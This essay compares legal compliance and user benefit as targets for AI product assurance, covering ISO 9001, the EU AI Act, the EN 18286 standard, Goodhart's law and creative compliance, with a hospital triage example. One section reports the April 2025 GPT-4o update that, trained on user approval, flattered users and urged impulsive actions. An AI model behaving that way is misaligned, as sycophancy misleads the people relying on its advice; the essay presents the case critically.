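# Legal compliance or user benefit as the target of AI assurance

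## What quality means and how products are shown to comply

Product assurance is the work of showing that a product, or the organisation that makes it, meets a stated target. The rules, standards, audits and tests used for this make up an assurance regime. Each regime needs a definition of quality for auditors to compare the product against. It can define quality as meeting the needs of the people who use the product, or as meeting the requirements of a law or regulation, in which case the regime has a compliance target. The European Union set a compliance target for artificial intelligence in October 2026, when it gave legal effect to EN 18286, a standard for AI providers that defines quality as meeting regulatory requirements. A provider is the organisation that develops an AI system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market under its own name.

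Both ideas of quality are much older than the AI industry. They come from twentieth-century manufacturing, where consultants argued over what factories should aim for.

### Fitness for use and conformance to requirements

Fitness for use means that a product is good if it serves its user's purpose. Writers usually credit the phrase to Joseph Juran, an American engineer and management consultant, although Baudin (2024), in *What is Quality?*, warns that many definitions attributed to Juran are hard to find in his books. Juran's *Quality Handbook*, as quoted in Quality Digest, gives two meanings of quality: features that meet customers' needs, and freedom from deficiencies, such as errors that force a factory to redo work or that surface once the product is in use. Better features generally cost more and raise the price, while fewer deficiencies generally save money, according to *Features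 of Quality & Definition of Quality Excellence*, a page from the consulting firm that carries on Juran's work.

Fitness for use is hard to measure. Juran distinguished a product's true characteristics, which users want but which may not be directly observable, from substitute characteristics, which an inspector can measure to predict the true ones. Baudin gives the example of a pastry shop. The real test of a cake is eating it, but the shop can't sell a cake that has been eaten, so it checks diameter and sugar content instead. A cake with half the sugar it should have is certainly defective, but one with the right diameter and sugar content may still taste bad. Economists and AI researchers call a substitute characteristic a proxy, meaning something measurable that stands in for what one cares about.

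Philip Crosby, another American consultant, wanted to get rid of the vagueness. "You can't manage with goodness as your definition of quality," he told an interviewer in IndustryWeek's *Philip Crosby*, and he proposed "conformance to carefully thought-out requirements" instead. Inspectors who disagree about whether a product is good can still settle whether it meets a written requirement, and so can a court. UMass Lowell's *Philip B. Crosby*, a summary of his book *Quality Without Tears*, explains that management should set the requirements so that everyone knows what the company expects of them and nobody has to rely on opinion.

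Juran's firm regards the two definitions as complementary, each useful at a different stage of the work. That seems right as long as the people writing the requirements are trying to capture what users need. Crosby's managers had a commercial reason to try, because a factory that conformed perfectly to a bad specification would lose customers. Crosby's definition still applies under a compliance target, but legislators write the requirements. They answer to the public at large and have aims, such as safety and fundamental rights, that a product's buyer may not share.

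### ISO 9000 and ISO 9001

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO), a federation of national standards bodies, combines both ideas in one definition. *Quality management*, the final draft of ISO's current vocabulary standard, ISO 9000, defines quality as the degree to which an object's inherent characteristics fulfil requirements. The wording resembles Crosby's, but ISO defines "requirement" broadly, as a "need or expectation that is stated, generally implied or obligatory". Requirements therefore include statutes, contract clauses and unwritten expectations that everyone in the trade takes for granted. A note to the definition adds that a company that wants highly satisfied customers may have to meet an expectation that is neither stated, implied nor obligatory.

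The European Union Agency for Railways' glossary entry *Customer satisfaction* reproduces the definition from the 2015 edition of ISO 9000, which describes satisfaction as the customer's perception of how far the product has fulfilled the customer's expectations. According to the entry's notes, a company can agree requirements with a customer, fulfil every one of them, and still leave the customer dissatisfied. A low number of complaints does not prove satisfaction either. The 2015 edition also included a product's "perceived value and benefit to the customer" in its quality, along with its function and performance. ISO's *Quality management* (2026) prints this older wording alongside the revised text.

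ISO 9001 turns this vocabulary into requirements for a quality management system, meaning an organisation's documented procedures for making its products meet the chosen definition of quality. ANSI's *ISO 9001:2026*, an overview from the American standards institute, says the standard reaches more than one million organisations in 189 countries. ISO published a new edition in September 2026, and LRQA's *ISO 9001 revision update*, from a certification company, expects a three-year transition. The revision adds requirements on quality culture and ethical behaviour and separates risks from opportunities, but ANSI reports that customer focus stays. The scope clause in the final draft, ISO's *Quality management systems* (2026), covers organisations that need to show they can consistently meet both customer requirements and applicable legal requirements, and that also aim to enhance customer satisfaction.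 Legal compliance is therefore already part of ISO 9001, and a standard that defines quality as compliance alone leaves out customer requirements and customer satisfaction.

There is a precedent for not measuring quality by customers' perceptions. Quality Magazine's *ISO 13485* (2008) explains that, in the editions then in force, the quality standard for medical devices replaced the duty to monitor those perceptions with a duty to monitor whether the company had met customer requirements. A device can be safe and effective but still dissatisfy the person wearing it because it causes discomfort.

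### One product, four combinations

An imaginary triage tool for a hospital emergency department shows how a product can comply with the rules without being useful. The tool reads each arriving patient's vital signs and the nurse's notes, and flags patients who should see a doctor at once. In this example, the rules require technical documentation, logs, a sensitivity of at least 80% (the share of urgent patients the tool flags) and a specificity of at least 75% (the share of non-urgent patients it leaves unflagged). The tool has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 80%. If 1,000 patients arrive and 50 are urgent, it will flag 45 of the urgent patients and, by mistake, 190 of the other 950.

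How useful the tool is depends on where it is used. In a hospital whose overstretched nurses would have spotted only 35 of the 50 urgent patients, it is compliant and probably useful, because ten more urgent patients get a doctor quickly, though there are many false alarms. In a hospital where experienced nurses already catch 45 and flag only 100 patients in all, the same tool is still compliant, because compliance here depends on the product and its maker's records, and neither has changed. But it finds no more urgent patients than the nurses did, and they now have 235 flags to work through.

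Suppose a different tool catches 48 of the 50 with hardly any false alarms, but its provider never documented the training data and its logs omit the model version. This tool is useful but non-compliant, so the law would keep it out of both hospitals. The missing records matter because the hospital would have no way to trace the fault if the tool began to miss heart attacks after an update. Some of the harm from non-compliance may therefore appear only later. A regime aimed at compliance and one aimed at benefit would both reject the remaining combination, a tool that misses half the urgent patients and has no records, so the choice of target matters for the two mixed cases.

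### Whose benefit

The discussion so far has not said whom the tool is useful to. The hospital is the deployer, the organisation or professional that uses an AI system under its own authority and often buys it. The nurse operates the tool. The patient is an affected person, someone the system affects, whether or not they use or buy it. Their interests overlap but can conflict over a single setting, such as a stricter threshold for raising a flag that the provider might offer.

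| Per 1,000 patients, 50 of them urgent | Original threshold | Stricter threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity / specificity | 90% / 80% | 80% / 92% |
| Urgent patients flagged | 45 | 40 |
| Urgent patients missed | 5 | 10 |
| Non-urgent patients flagged | 190 | 76 |
| Total flags to work through | 235 | 116 |

The nurse handles half as many flags and the hospital saves doctors' time, but an additional five urgent patients sit in the waiting room. Other patients gain because fewer false alarms go ahead of them in the queue, so interests differ even among affected persons. Both settings satisfy the imagined rules, which leave the choice to whoever controls the threshold.

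Quality management has tended to smooth over such conflicts by broadening the definition of "customer". Juran's firm counts anyone the product affects as a customer, including patients, suppliers, investors and the media. ISO defines "customer" more narrowly and adds "interested party", meaning a person or organisation that can affect a decision or activity, be affected by it, or believe itself to be affected. The added term gives affected people only limited protection. Under the 2015 wording, the *relevant* interested parties are those whose unmet needs pose a significant risk to the organisation's own sustainability. A patient who never learns that a tool ranked them too low poses little such risk to the company that sold it. In the 2026 draft of ISO 9001, the organisation itself determines which parties are relevant and which of their requirements its quality system will address.

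From here on, user benefit means how far a system does what the people who use it need. In the triage case, the user is the nurse, who needs to find the urgent patients without being overwhelmed by alarms. The hospital's interest as deployer and the patient's interest as an affected person are named separately, except where one person has two roles, such as a doctor who buys a tool for a one-person practice and also uses it. User benefit also differs from customer satisfaction, because the customer of a triage tool is the hospital, whose managers may be pleased with a product that the nurses have learned to ignore.

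ISO 9001 directs a company's attention first to its paying customers, whereas a law can direct it to people who pay nothing and have no say in the purchase. It is therefore too simple to call a customer-centred standard humane and a legal one bureaucratic.

### From legal requirement to market in the EU

The AI Act, in force since 1 August 2024, applies to companies through the same series of steps as other EU product law. If the triage tool is a high-risk system under the Act, it has to meet essential requirements, which are results that an EU product law demands without saying how to achieve them. For high-risk AI, these are in Articles 9 to 15 and cover matters such as risk management, data governance, record-keeping, human oversight and accuracy.

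Standards bodies turn these into engineering terms. Harmonised standards are European standards written at the Commission's request to support an EU law. The Commission first asked CEN and Cenelec, two European standards organisations, to write such standards for AI in 2023. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025) is a new request, issued after what the Commission called "significant delays". It covers ten subjects, including quality management systems for providers. It allows CEN and Cenelec to build on ISO standards only where these are compatible with the purpose and approach of the Act, including its definitions. They therefore could not simply adopt an existing ISO standard based on a different idea of quality.

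*Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union* (Bisconti and Galisai, 2026) describes how a standard is drafted. A joint technical committee writes the text with a controlled vocabulary, in which "shall" marks a requirement and "should" a recommendation. An annex maps the standard's requirements to specific provisions of the law, and independent consultants appointed by the Commission check the mapping. The national standards bodies then comment and vote.

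A standard approved by the standards bodies gains special legal effect only after the Commission has checked that it satisfies the legal requirements it aims to cover and published a reference to it in the Official Journal, the EU's gazette. That citation creates the presumption of conformity, which means that a provider who follows the standard counts as meeting the requirements it covers, unless someone shows otherwise. A provider may instead prove compliance by its own method, but it then has to defend that method "line by line", as Bisconti and Galisai put it. Most companies will presumably prefer the standard, so its definition of quality matters even though following it is voluntary.

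The next step is conformity assessment. Depending on the product, the provider either checks its own work under a procedure called internal control or brings in an outside assessor, known as a notified body. Once the product is on sale, national market surveillance authorities can demand the provider's documentation and have the product corrected or withdrawn if it does not comply.

The chain gives the provider a stable target and gives assessors evidence they can compare across companies. It also carries forward the legislators' original choices. If they left out something that nurses need, the presumption of conformity gives nobody later in the chain a reason to add it.

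### Checking the maker and checking the product

An assessor can audit an organisation's management system or test its product. The audit checks whether the organisation has the procedures the standard requires and follows them, while a test of the triage tool measures, say, how many urgent patients it flags. ISO describes the requirements of ISO 9001 as "complementary to requirements for products and services", so a certificate for the system cannot replace a test of the product. A company can have excellent procedures for recording, reviewing and releasing a tool that does little good. ISO also distinguishes internal audits from audits by a customer and audits by an independent body. Of these, a customer's audit is the most likely to check whether the product suits that customer.

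General AI standards tend to prescribe procedures because they cannot set one pass mark for every sector. Bisconti and Galisai point out that the same model can give different outputs for the same input, and that an error rate tolerable in content moderation would be intolerable in medical diagnosis. A general standard can still require a provider to test for robustness and document the result. Bisconti and Galisai would leave pass marks to sectoral standards. A standard for clinical triage, for example, could fix minimum sensitivity and specificity and require reliable confidence estimates across demographic groups. Without such a standard, an auditor may be able to confirm that the provider set a threshold and met it, but would have no external benchmark for judging whether the threshold was adequate.

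Engineers distinguish verification, which is checking that a product meets its specification, from validation, which is checking that the specification suits the purpose. If a triage tool's specification requires 90% sensitivity, the provider can verify the tool by showing that it reaches 90% on a well-chosen set of past cases. To validate it, the provider would have to show that a tool with that sensitivity and that many false alarms can sort patients in a working emergency department.

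Validation is the closest thing to a test of user benefit in ordinary engineering practice, but in EU law it is tied to the system's intended purpose, which is the use the provider states in its instructions, sales material and technical documents. A provider that describes its tool as "assigning an urgency category to adult patients" can validate it by showing that the categories are mostly correct. It does not have to show whether the nurses needed another opinion on urgency or something else entirely, because the stated purpose does not cover that question.

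## Why effort moves towards whatever is audited

The provider in the triage example is free to find out what nurses need. But its engineers have limited time, and the law would penalise it for missing logs, not for selling a tool that nurses ignore. Economists and social scientists have studied this kind of situation since the 1970s, mostly in schools, workplaces and central banks, and they largely agree that effort moves towards whatever someone checks. Checking doesn't always do harm, and much of the research since then has tried to find out when it does.

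### Goodhart's law

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) quotes the law's original form from a 1975 paper on monetary policy by the British economist Charles Goodhart. Goodhart warned that a pattern found in past statistics is likely to "collapse" once policymakers lean on it to control something. For example, a central bank might notice that inflation follows some measure of the money supply, try to hold that measure down, and find that inflation no longer follows it.

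According to *Building Less Flawed Metrics* (Manheim, 2020), the American psychologist Donald Campbell noticed the problem before Goodhart. Campbell's *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change* (1976) began as a 1974 conference paper. Campbell's law holds that the more decision-makers rely on a social statistic, the more people will try to corrupt it, and the more its use will "distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor". This claim is stronger than Goodhart's because it implies that a regulator who relies on a bad metric may lose information and also worsen the thing it cares about.

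The most familiar wording of Goodhart's law, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's *'Improving ratings'* (1997), which is about audits of British universities. Strathern observed that these audits examined a university's provision for education more than the education itself. An audit of a provider's quality management system has the same limitation.

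Manheim and Garrabrant describe a regulator who cares about a goal G but cannot fully observe it, so the regulator accepts anything that scores above a threshold on a metric M. Product approval works similarly. They identify at least four mechanisms by which G and M can diverge.

Regressional Goodhart can occur without any bad behaviour. If M is G plus random noise, the highest scorers are probably both good and lucky. Suppose a hospital group tests many triage tools, each on 200 past urgent cases. The tools' true sensitivities average 85%, with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points, and a test of that size adds noise of about 2.5 points. A tool that scores 91% then has an expected true sensitivity of only about 88.5%. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an overview of theoretical problems about AI agents, treats this form as the easiest to deal with, because Bayesian statistics provides a correction.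 The hospital group can discount the score, but it will still sometimes buy the wrong tool.

In extremal Goodhart, selection pushes products into a range where the old relationship between metric and goal no longer holds. When companies keep a list of risks for their own use, a longer list probably reflects more thought. If auditors start to reward length, a provider may list 900 risks, and its staff will struggle to find the three that could kill a patient. *Embedded Agency* describes this form as harder to anticipate because the change in behaviour is sharp.

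A regulator can also break the link between a measure and its goal by intervening, which is called causal Goodhart. Suppose AI companies with safety committees have fewer failures because careful managers tend both to set up committees and to test their products well. A law that makes committees compulsory will give careless companies committees without making their managers careful, so inspectors will no longer be able to infer careful management from the presence of a committee.

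Adversarial Goodhart occurs when someone knows the metric and has different aims from whoever set it. Manheim and Garrabrant illustrate it with the story, possibly a legend, that people in colonial India bred cobras to collect a reward for dead ones. A provider that learned which patient records a test laboratory used could tune its tool to those records, much as carmakers programmed engines to recognise an emissions test.

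Manheim and Garrabrant point out that these effects matter more the harder someone optimises the metric. Fines and exclusion from the market make companies work harder to meet a legal target, which makes the target effective but also makes its flaws more harmful.

How much harm comes from optimising a metric depends on how the metric differs from the true goal. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak law, where pushing the metric too far is useless for the goal, from a strong one, where it is harmful. They prove that which law applies depends on the tails of the distribution of the discrepancy between metric and goal. Roughly, if the two never differ by much, a very high score still requires real quality. If they occasionally differ enormously, the products with the highest scores may mostly be those for which the metric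 failed. Someone designing a conformity test should therefore worry less about its average error than about whether a bad product could ever pass it easily.

### Several tasks and one audit

Goodhart's law concerns a single goal and its metric, but a provider has several jobs to do at once. The standard economic analysis of that situation is *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991), which tries to explain why employers so often pay fixed wages, even when they have good measures of output and workers respond strongly to bonuses. The paper argues that a bonus both motivates work and affects how workers divide their attention among their duties.

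They give the example of paying teachers by their students' test scores. Supporters expect teachers to work harder at teaching. Opponents expect them to drop curiosity, creative thinking and writing in favour of the narrow skills the exam tests, and would rather pay a flat salary.

Holmstrom and Milgrom use the example of a building contractor to show that the opponents can be right. The homeowner can measure whether the work finishes on time but not whether the contractor takes care over details. The contractor doesn't mind working up to a certain number of hours and has no preference about how to divide them between speed and care. At a fixed wage, the contractor will therefore work those hours and divide them as the homeowner asks. Once there is a bonus for finishing on time, however small, every hour spent on details costs the contractor money, so the contractor spends all the hours on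 speed. If a careless job is worthless to the homeowner, the best bonus is zero, even if the contractor is indifferent to risk.

A result this stark depends on assuming that time can move freely from one task to the other. More generally, the harder one task is to measure, the weaker the incentives should be for any other task that competes with it. When tasks support each other, rewarding the measurable one becomes more attractive instead.

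Unlike an employer, a regulator can't pay a provider a fixed wage. If the regulator relaxes its rules, the provider still has customers who will pay more for a useful product, so an illustration of AI assurance needs to include the reward from customers.

### A worked example

The numbers in this illustration are invented. A provider puts effort *a* into what the rules name, such as logs and documentation. It puts effort *b* into what they don't, such as watching nurses use the tool and redesigning its alerts. It earns *p* for each unit of *a*, through access to the market and fines avoided, and *m* for each unit of *b*, through sales. Its payoff is

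*p·a + m·b − (a² + b²)/2 − k·a·b*

The squared terms make each further unit of effort cost more than the last. *k*, which lies between −1 and 1, measures how far the tasks compete. When *k* is positive, work on one task raises the cost of work on the other, for instance because both need the same engineers.

The provider increases each effort until another unit would cost as much as it earns. That gives *p = a + k·b* and *m = b + k·a*, and solving the pair gives

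*a = (p − k·m)/(1 − k²)* and *b = (m − k·p)/(1 − k²)*

Suppose *k* is 0.5, *m* is 1, and the regulator raises *p* from 1 to 1.5. The effect on other people depends on how much each kind of effort is worth to them.

| | *p* = 1 | *p* = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Audited effort, *a* | 0.67 | 1.33 |
| Unaudited effort, *b* | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| Total value if a unit of *a* is worth 1 and a unit of *b* is worth 3 | 2.67 | 2.33 |
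| Total value if a unit of *a* is worth 3 and a unit of *b* is worth 1 | 2.67 | 4.33 |

The provider behaves identically in the last two rows. Stronger enforcement does harm in one and a lot of good in the other only because the value of the audited work differs.

Each unit added to *p* raises *a* by 1/(1 − *k*²) and lowers *b* by *k* times as much. So as long as both efforts stay positive, more pressure raises the total value when a unit of *a* is worth more than *k* times a unit of *b*. With *k* at 0.5, for example, pressure helps even if the audited work is worth only slightly more than half as much as the unaudited work. Holmstrom and Milgrom's formula for the best reward contains the same comparison. They find that when the measured task's value falls far enough below this threshold, the best reward for it may be negative, even though the task has some value.

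At *p* = 2, unaudited effort reaches zero. More pressure then raises total value again, because there is no unaudited effort left to displace. But in the case where *b* is worth more, *p* would have to reach 2.67 to recover the original total.

If the tasks support each other, *k* is negative and pressure always helps. For example, logs that record the model version may make it much easier to find out why nurses distrust an alert. With *k* at −0.5, the same increase in *p* raises *a* from 2 to 2.67 and *b* from 2 to 2.33. Disputes about whether AI rules help or hurt users may therefore be largely about the sign and size of *k*, which depend on how engineers spend their time and can't be determined by reading the rules.

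Unaudited effort halves in both cases in the table, so nurses who benefit only from *b* are worse off even when the total rises to 4.33. Lawmakers might reasonably accept that loss if *a* protects patients.

### Displacement, gaming and omission

The fall in *b* illustrates displacement, where effort moves away from whatever nobody audits. A compliance target can also diverge from user benefit in two other ways that the worked example does not include.

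Gaming means meeting a test without serving its purpose. Holmstrom and Milgrom mention a South Carolina teacher who in 1989 gave geography students the answers to a statewide test to improve the teacher's own performance rating. In the worked example, every unit of *a* is worth the same. But a provider that can produce convincing paperwork without doing the work behind it will report a higher *a* while each unit becomes worth less.

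Omission means that the legal text never named something that mattered, and it can occur without any change in effort. A provider that had no plans to study false alarms won't start because of a law that doesn't mention them. The nurses who use its tool are no worse off than they would have been without the law, although a certificate may give the hospital more confidence in the tool than it deserves. Displacement, in which effort moves towards what is audited, does leave the nurses worse off than before.

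The remedies differ too. Legislators can repair an omission by amending the text, though the new requirement may displace something else. Regulators can make gaming harder with unpredictable tests or evidence from ordinary use. Neither remedy necessarily stops displacement, because even genuine audited work may take up time that would have done more good elsewhere. To limit displacement, the regulator could reduce the pressure or choose requirements that providers can meet by doing work their users already want.

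### Why the law leaves room

*Incomplete Law* (Pistor and Xu, 2003) argues that no general law unambiguously specifies every potentially harmful action, and that better drafting can reduce omissions but can't eliminate them. Some laws fail to address certain actions, while others use open-ended terms with unclear boundaries. Contracts have the same problem, but laws apply to more people, cover more varied cases and last longer. Rapid technical change makes the problem worse, including for rules on AI.

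A legislature could get closer to completeness by writing a separate law for each company. American states did something like this in the nineteenth century, when they incorporated companies one bill at a time. Pistor and Xu note that such laws are expensive to make, attract lobbying and give no guidance to anyone else. Delaware banned the practice in its constitution in 1897.

Gaps and ambiguities will remain in the law, so someone needs the power to interpret it, adapt it and extend it to new cases, which Pistor and Xu call residual lawmaking power. Courts use this power after the event, when someone sues. Regulators can also use it in advance and on their own initiative. Pistor and Xu prefer regulators where harmful actions can be described in standard terms and the harm to third parties could be large. In EU product law, the standards bodies hold some of this power in practice, though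 they can settle ambiguities more easily than they can fill gaps.

Drafters can reduce ambiguity by writing precise rules, or reduce gaps by writing broad ones. Companies have found ways to comply unhelpfully with both.

Precise rules are especially open to creative compliance, which means keeping to the letter of a law while defeating its purpose. *When Compliance Is Not the Solution but the Problem* (McBarnet, 2001) gives an example from British payroll taxes. Some financial firms paid large bonuses in shares because neither the employer nor the employee owed national insurance contributions on them. The government extended the charge to anything traded on a recognised exchange, so firms began paying bonuses in fine wine.

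British companies could use a more elaborate method to keep debts out of their accounts. A parent company had to include its subsidiaries' debts, but under the Companies Act 1985 another company counted as a subsidiary only if the parent owned more than half its equity or controlled who sat on its board. A parent could therefore split the shares equally with its bank, have each appoint half the directors, and give its own directors two votes each. The parent then controlled every decision but met neither test, so the other company's debts stayed out of its accounts.

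McBarnet found that household-name companies routinely used such devices. McBarnet (2006) later pointed out that much of the misleading accounting at Enron, the American energy company that collapsed in 2001, also relied on legal devices. Similarly, if rules covered AI tools that "assign an urgency category", a provider could sell one that sorted patients by "predicted length of visit", knowing that nurses would read the order as urgency.

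Regulators have responded with principles based on substance. The Companies Act 1989 introduced a broader test of whether one company actually dominated another, and a British accounting standard required companies to report the substance of their transactions. These principles make the wine and the two-vote directors harder to defend, but they also bring back the open-ended language that Pistor and Xu describe, which companies can exploit in a different way.

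Lauren Edelman, an American sociologist, studied how employers responded to broadly worded civil rights law. Employers set up equal opportunity offices, grievance procedures and antidiscrimination policies, although no statute explicitly required any particular structure. Such structures are symbolic compliance when they display attention to the law but do little to achieve its aims. *When “Best Practices” Win, Employees Lose* (Krieger, Best and Edelman, 2015) reviews evidence that many of these structures were ineffective, sometimes because employers gave the new offices no authority to change anything.

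The structures nevertheless changed what judges accepted as compliance. Edelman, Krieger and colleagues found in *When organizations rule* that grievance procedures and similar structures first became symbols of compliance within organisations, and that judges then came to rely on them too. Krieger and colleagues examined a representative sample of federal opinions from the 35 years after the Civil Rights Act of 1964. Employers were much more likely to win when the judge inferred fair treatment from the presence of a structure without asking whether it worked. This was especially true in opinions by liberal judges, who otherwise tended to favour employees. Some of the employers' advantage may reflect weaker claims against well-run employers, but judges can't tell which employers are well run if they don't examine the grievance procedures.

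Agreements that set goals and timetables for hiring or promoting women and minorities, and held the employer accountable for meeting them, did increase the number of managers from those groups. Diversity training and networking programmes had little effect. The agreements seem to have worked because they named a result that someone could count.

*Let's Talk* (2019), a review of Edelman's *Working Law* (2016), identifies three conditions that contribute to symbolic compliance: ambiguous law, a lack of clear outcome measures, and legal intermediaries who interpret the law for companies. AI assurance is likely to meet all three, at least at first. General AI standards set few pass marks, and a provider new to regulation will often hire consultants to tell it what an auditor expects. The research also suggests a risk in Holmstrom and Milgrom's advice to give easily measured tasks to one worker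 and the rest to another. A separate compliance team would protect the product designers' time, but it could end up like the equal opportunity offices, producing good records and having no influence over the product.

### User approval as a target

A regime that aimed at user benefit would face many of the same difficulties, because it too would need a proxy, which providers would then pursue. OpenAI showed how this can go wrong in April 2025, when it withdrew a days-old update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, because the update flattered people.

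OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company trained the model by rating its responses with a set of reward signals and making highly rated responses more likely. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI had good reason to think this would help, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. But users sometimes prefer agreeable answers, and OpenAI's early assessment was that the update's changes, taken together, weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. Other changes, including some to the model's memory of past conversations, may have contributed.

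The updated model complimented users, but it also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. OpenAI's automated evaluations had looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers reported that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the users' approval and launched the update.

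The rollout finished on Friday 25 April. By Sunday OpenAI had seen enough to change the model's standing instructions, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. OpenAI's first statement on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, reported that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week.

This looks like extremal Goodhart. Approval was a reasonable guide to usefulness when OpenAI trained its models mainly for other qualities, but became a worse one once training pushed towards approval itself. This also shows why user benefit has to mean more than satisfaction. Someone deciding whether to quit a job may enjoy hearing that the plan is brilliant but still need to hear what is wrong with it.

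OpenAI said it would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction instead. That is probably a better proxy, but it takes longer to collect, and some people may go on enjoying flattery for a long time. Experts told Fortune (2025) that the problem affected the whole industry and had no easy fix.

A written requirement would not have been enough either. OpenAI's Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave, already discouraged sycophancy, but none of the pre-launch checks specifically measured it.

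User feedback let OpenAI reverse its mistake in less than a week, whereas a legislature may need years to amend a law. But OpenAI had chosen the proxy, run the tests and decided to launch, and no outsider could have stopped it. The company has since promised to block launches over qualitative concerns, even when user trials look good. A company can do this with its own product, but a public authority that blocked a product because experts found it slightly off would have trouble defending the decision in court. The authority therefore has a stronger reason than Crosby's factory managers did to want its requirements in writing.

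## The European quality standard for AI providers, EN 18286

Article 17 of the EU AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to run a quality management system and lists what it must include, such as a strategy for complying with the law, procedures for testing and a process for reporting serious incidents. EN 18286 turns this list into procedures that a company can set up and an assessor can check. Its aim is legal compliance, as its full title indicates, *Artificial intelligence – Quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. It is the first standard written for the Act to gain legal effect.

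### From the Commission's request to legal effect

The Commission first requested AI standards in May 2023, more than a year before the Act entered into force. That December, ISO and its counterpart for electrical standards, the IEC, published ISO/IEC 42001, which describes how organisations should manage their work on AI. Adopting it would have saved the European committee a lot of drafting, but the Commission's AI Office indicated in May 2024 that ISO/IEC 42001 did not fully fit the final text of the Act, according to *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*, standards specialist Adam Leon Smith's account of the European draft. CEN and Cenelec began work on a new standard in October 2024.

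The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that ISO/IEC 42001 has different goals and definitions from the quality management system that the Act requires. Under ISO/IEC 42001, a company sets its own objectives for AI and selects specific safeguards, called controls, from a list. According to Smith, a harmonised standard may not leave such decisions to the provider. Suppose the triage provider decided that detailed logs were not worth their cost. It might leave out the relevant control, record its reasons and still obtain an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. If that certificate also created a presumption of conformity, the provider would have excused itself from a legal duty.

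EN 18286 borrows heavily from ISO/IEC 42001. According to notes in CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18286* (2025), the draft released for comment, its clauses on top management, quality policy and quality objectives are modified versions of those in ISO/IEC 42001, with criteria that follow from the regulatory purpose. A clause on documenting corrective action is identical. A company that already follows ISO/IEC 42001 can therefore keep many of its procedures, but it must use them to meet different goals.

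Providers must meet the essential requirements, but they have some choice of method. They can use a harmonised standard, common specifications adopted by the Commission, another standard, or a technique of their own. The draft gives the example of a company that makes AI fall detectors and relies on an in-house solution based on a detailed risk assessment.

CEN and Cenelec circulated the draft from 30 October 2025 to 22 January 2026. National standards bodies could vote and comment on it, while 17 partner and liaison organisations could comment, including the European Trade Union Confederation, ANEC, which represents consumers in European standardisation, and Equinet, a network of equality bodies. The work was already running late by then, and the preamble to a July 2026 regulation amending the Act mentions the delay in preparing standards.

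The formal vote on EN 18286 closed on 11 June 2026, according to the catalogue entry in iTeh Standards' *Artificial intelligence* (2026). Digital Policy Alert, a database of technology regulation, lists 12 July as the date EN 18286:2026 was adopted. It also records that the Commission published Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274 in the Official Journal and that the standard took effect as a harmonised standard on 14 October 2026.

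### How the draft changes ISO's definitions

Many definitions in the October 2025 draft include a note on where the wording came from and what the committee changed. The committee could revise the definitions again before the final vote, so the published wording may differ.

| Term | ISO | October 2025 draft |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | Degree to which an object's inherent characteristics fulfil requirements | "set of characteristics of an object that fulfils regulatory requirements" |
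| Requirement | Need or expectation that is stated, generally implied or obligatory | Need or expectation that is "stated and obligatory" |
| Requirements for the product | Those of customers and of the law | Those "derived from regulatory requirements" |
| Complaint | Expression of dissatisfaction to an organisation about its product or service, where the person expects a response | Claim that a system breaks regulatory requirements or has caused harm |

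The committee added "regulatory" to ISO's definition of quality and deleted "degree" and "inherent". Under ISO's definition, one triage tool can be of higher quality than another. Without "degree", the draft only distinguishes tools that fulfil the regulatory requirements from tools that don't, so a provider can't raise a tool's quality by going well beyond them. ISO uses "inherent" to exclude characteristics assigned to a product, such as its price. Deleting it may allow the definition to cover documentation and instructions, which the Act also regulates.

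According to one note to the definition, quality includes the legally required protection of health, safety and fundamental rights. According to another, this concept of quality differs from the one in ISO 9001, "which includes expectations of customers".

The draft changes the definition of "requirement" more than the committee's source note suggests. The note mentions only the removal of "generally implied", but the draft also replaces "or" with "and", so a need must now be both stated and obligatory to count as a requirement. If a hospital emails the provider to ask for fewer false alarms, it has stated a need, but the provider has no obligation to meet it. If the hospital writes a limit on false alarms into the purchase contract, the limit becomes a requirement, but not a regulatory one. The provider can therefore breach the contract without any loss of quality as the draft defines it.

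The draft gives no ISO source for its definition of "AI system requirements", the specifications that engineers work from. Under ISO 9001, a company collects requirements from its customers as well as from the law, whereas the draft has the provider translate regulatory requirements into explicit features. The specifications must also include "other requirements essential for design and development". This leaves some room for requirements that aren't in the law, but the provider can decide which ones are essential.

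Clause 4.2 of the draft is now titled "Identifying regulatory requirements", but the draft's ISO 9001 comparison table still lists it under ISO's title, "Understanding the needs and expectations of interested parties".

The narrower meaning of "complaint" affects what happens after a sale. Nurses who report that a tool raises too many alarms have complained in ISO's sense, and a company following ISO 9001 would have to deal with their dissatisfaction. Under the draft, their report is a complaint only if they also claim that the tool breaks the rules or causes harm. Harm can be psychological or economic, so a nurse's report of exhaustion might qualify. A report that the tool is useless would not, although the provider may still record it as feedback.

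The final text also seems to give less prominence to improvement. The draft's scope covered the "definition, implementation, maintenance and improvement" of a quality management system. The published scope, which both iTeh Standards and StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence* reproduce, covers only definition, implementation and maintenance. A scope clause is a summary, so the body of the standard may still include the duty to improve.

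The draft was inconsistent about continual improvement of the quality management system. Clause 4.1 required it, while clause 10.3, the clause on improvement, only recommended it. Both clauses concern the company's procedures, and neither would have obliged the triage provider to make its alerts more useful from one version to the next. Nurses would therefore probably lose little if clause 10.3 were removed.

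### Where users' needs return

The draft addresses users' needs mainly through the system's intended purpose. The provider must determine this purpose at the start, and the specifications, tests, validation and instructions all depend on it. A provider of a triage tool that promised to help nurses find urgent patients without adding to their workload would have to show that the tool can do so. Each additional promise creates more work for the provider, so it has a reason to describe the purpose narrowly.

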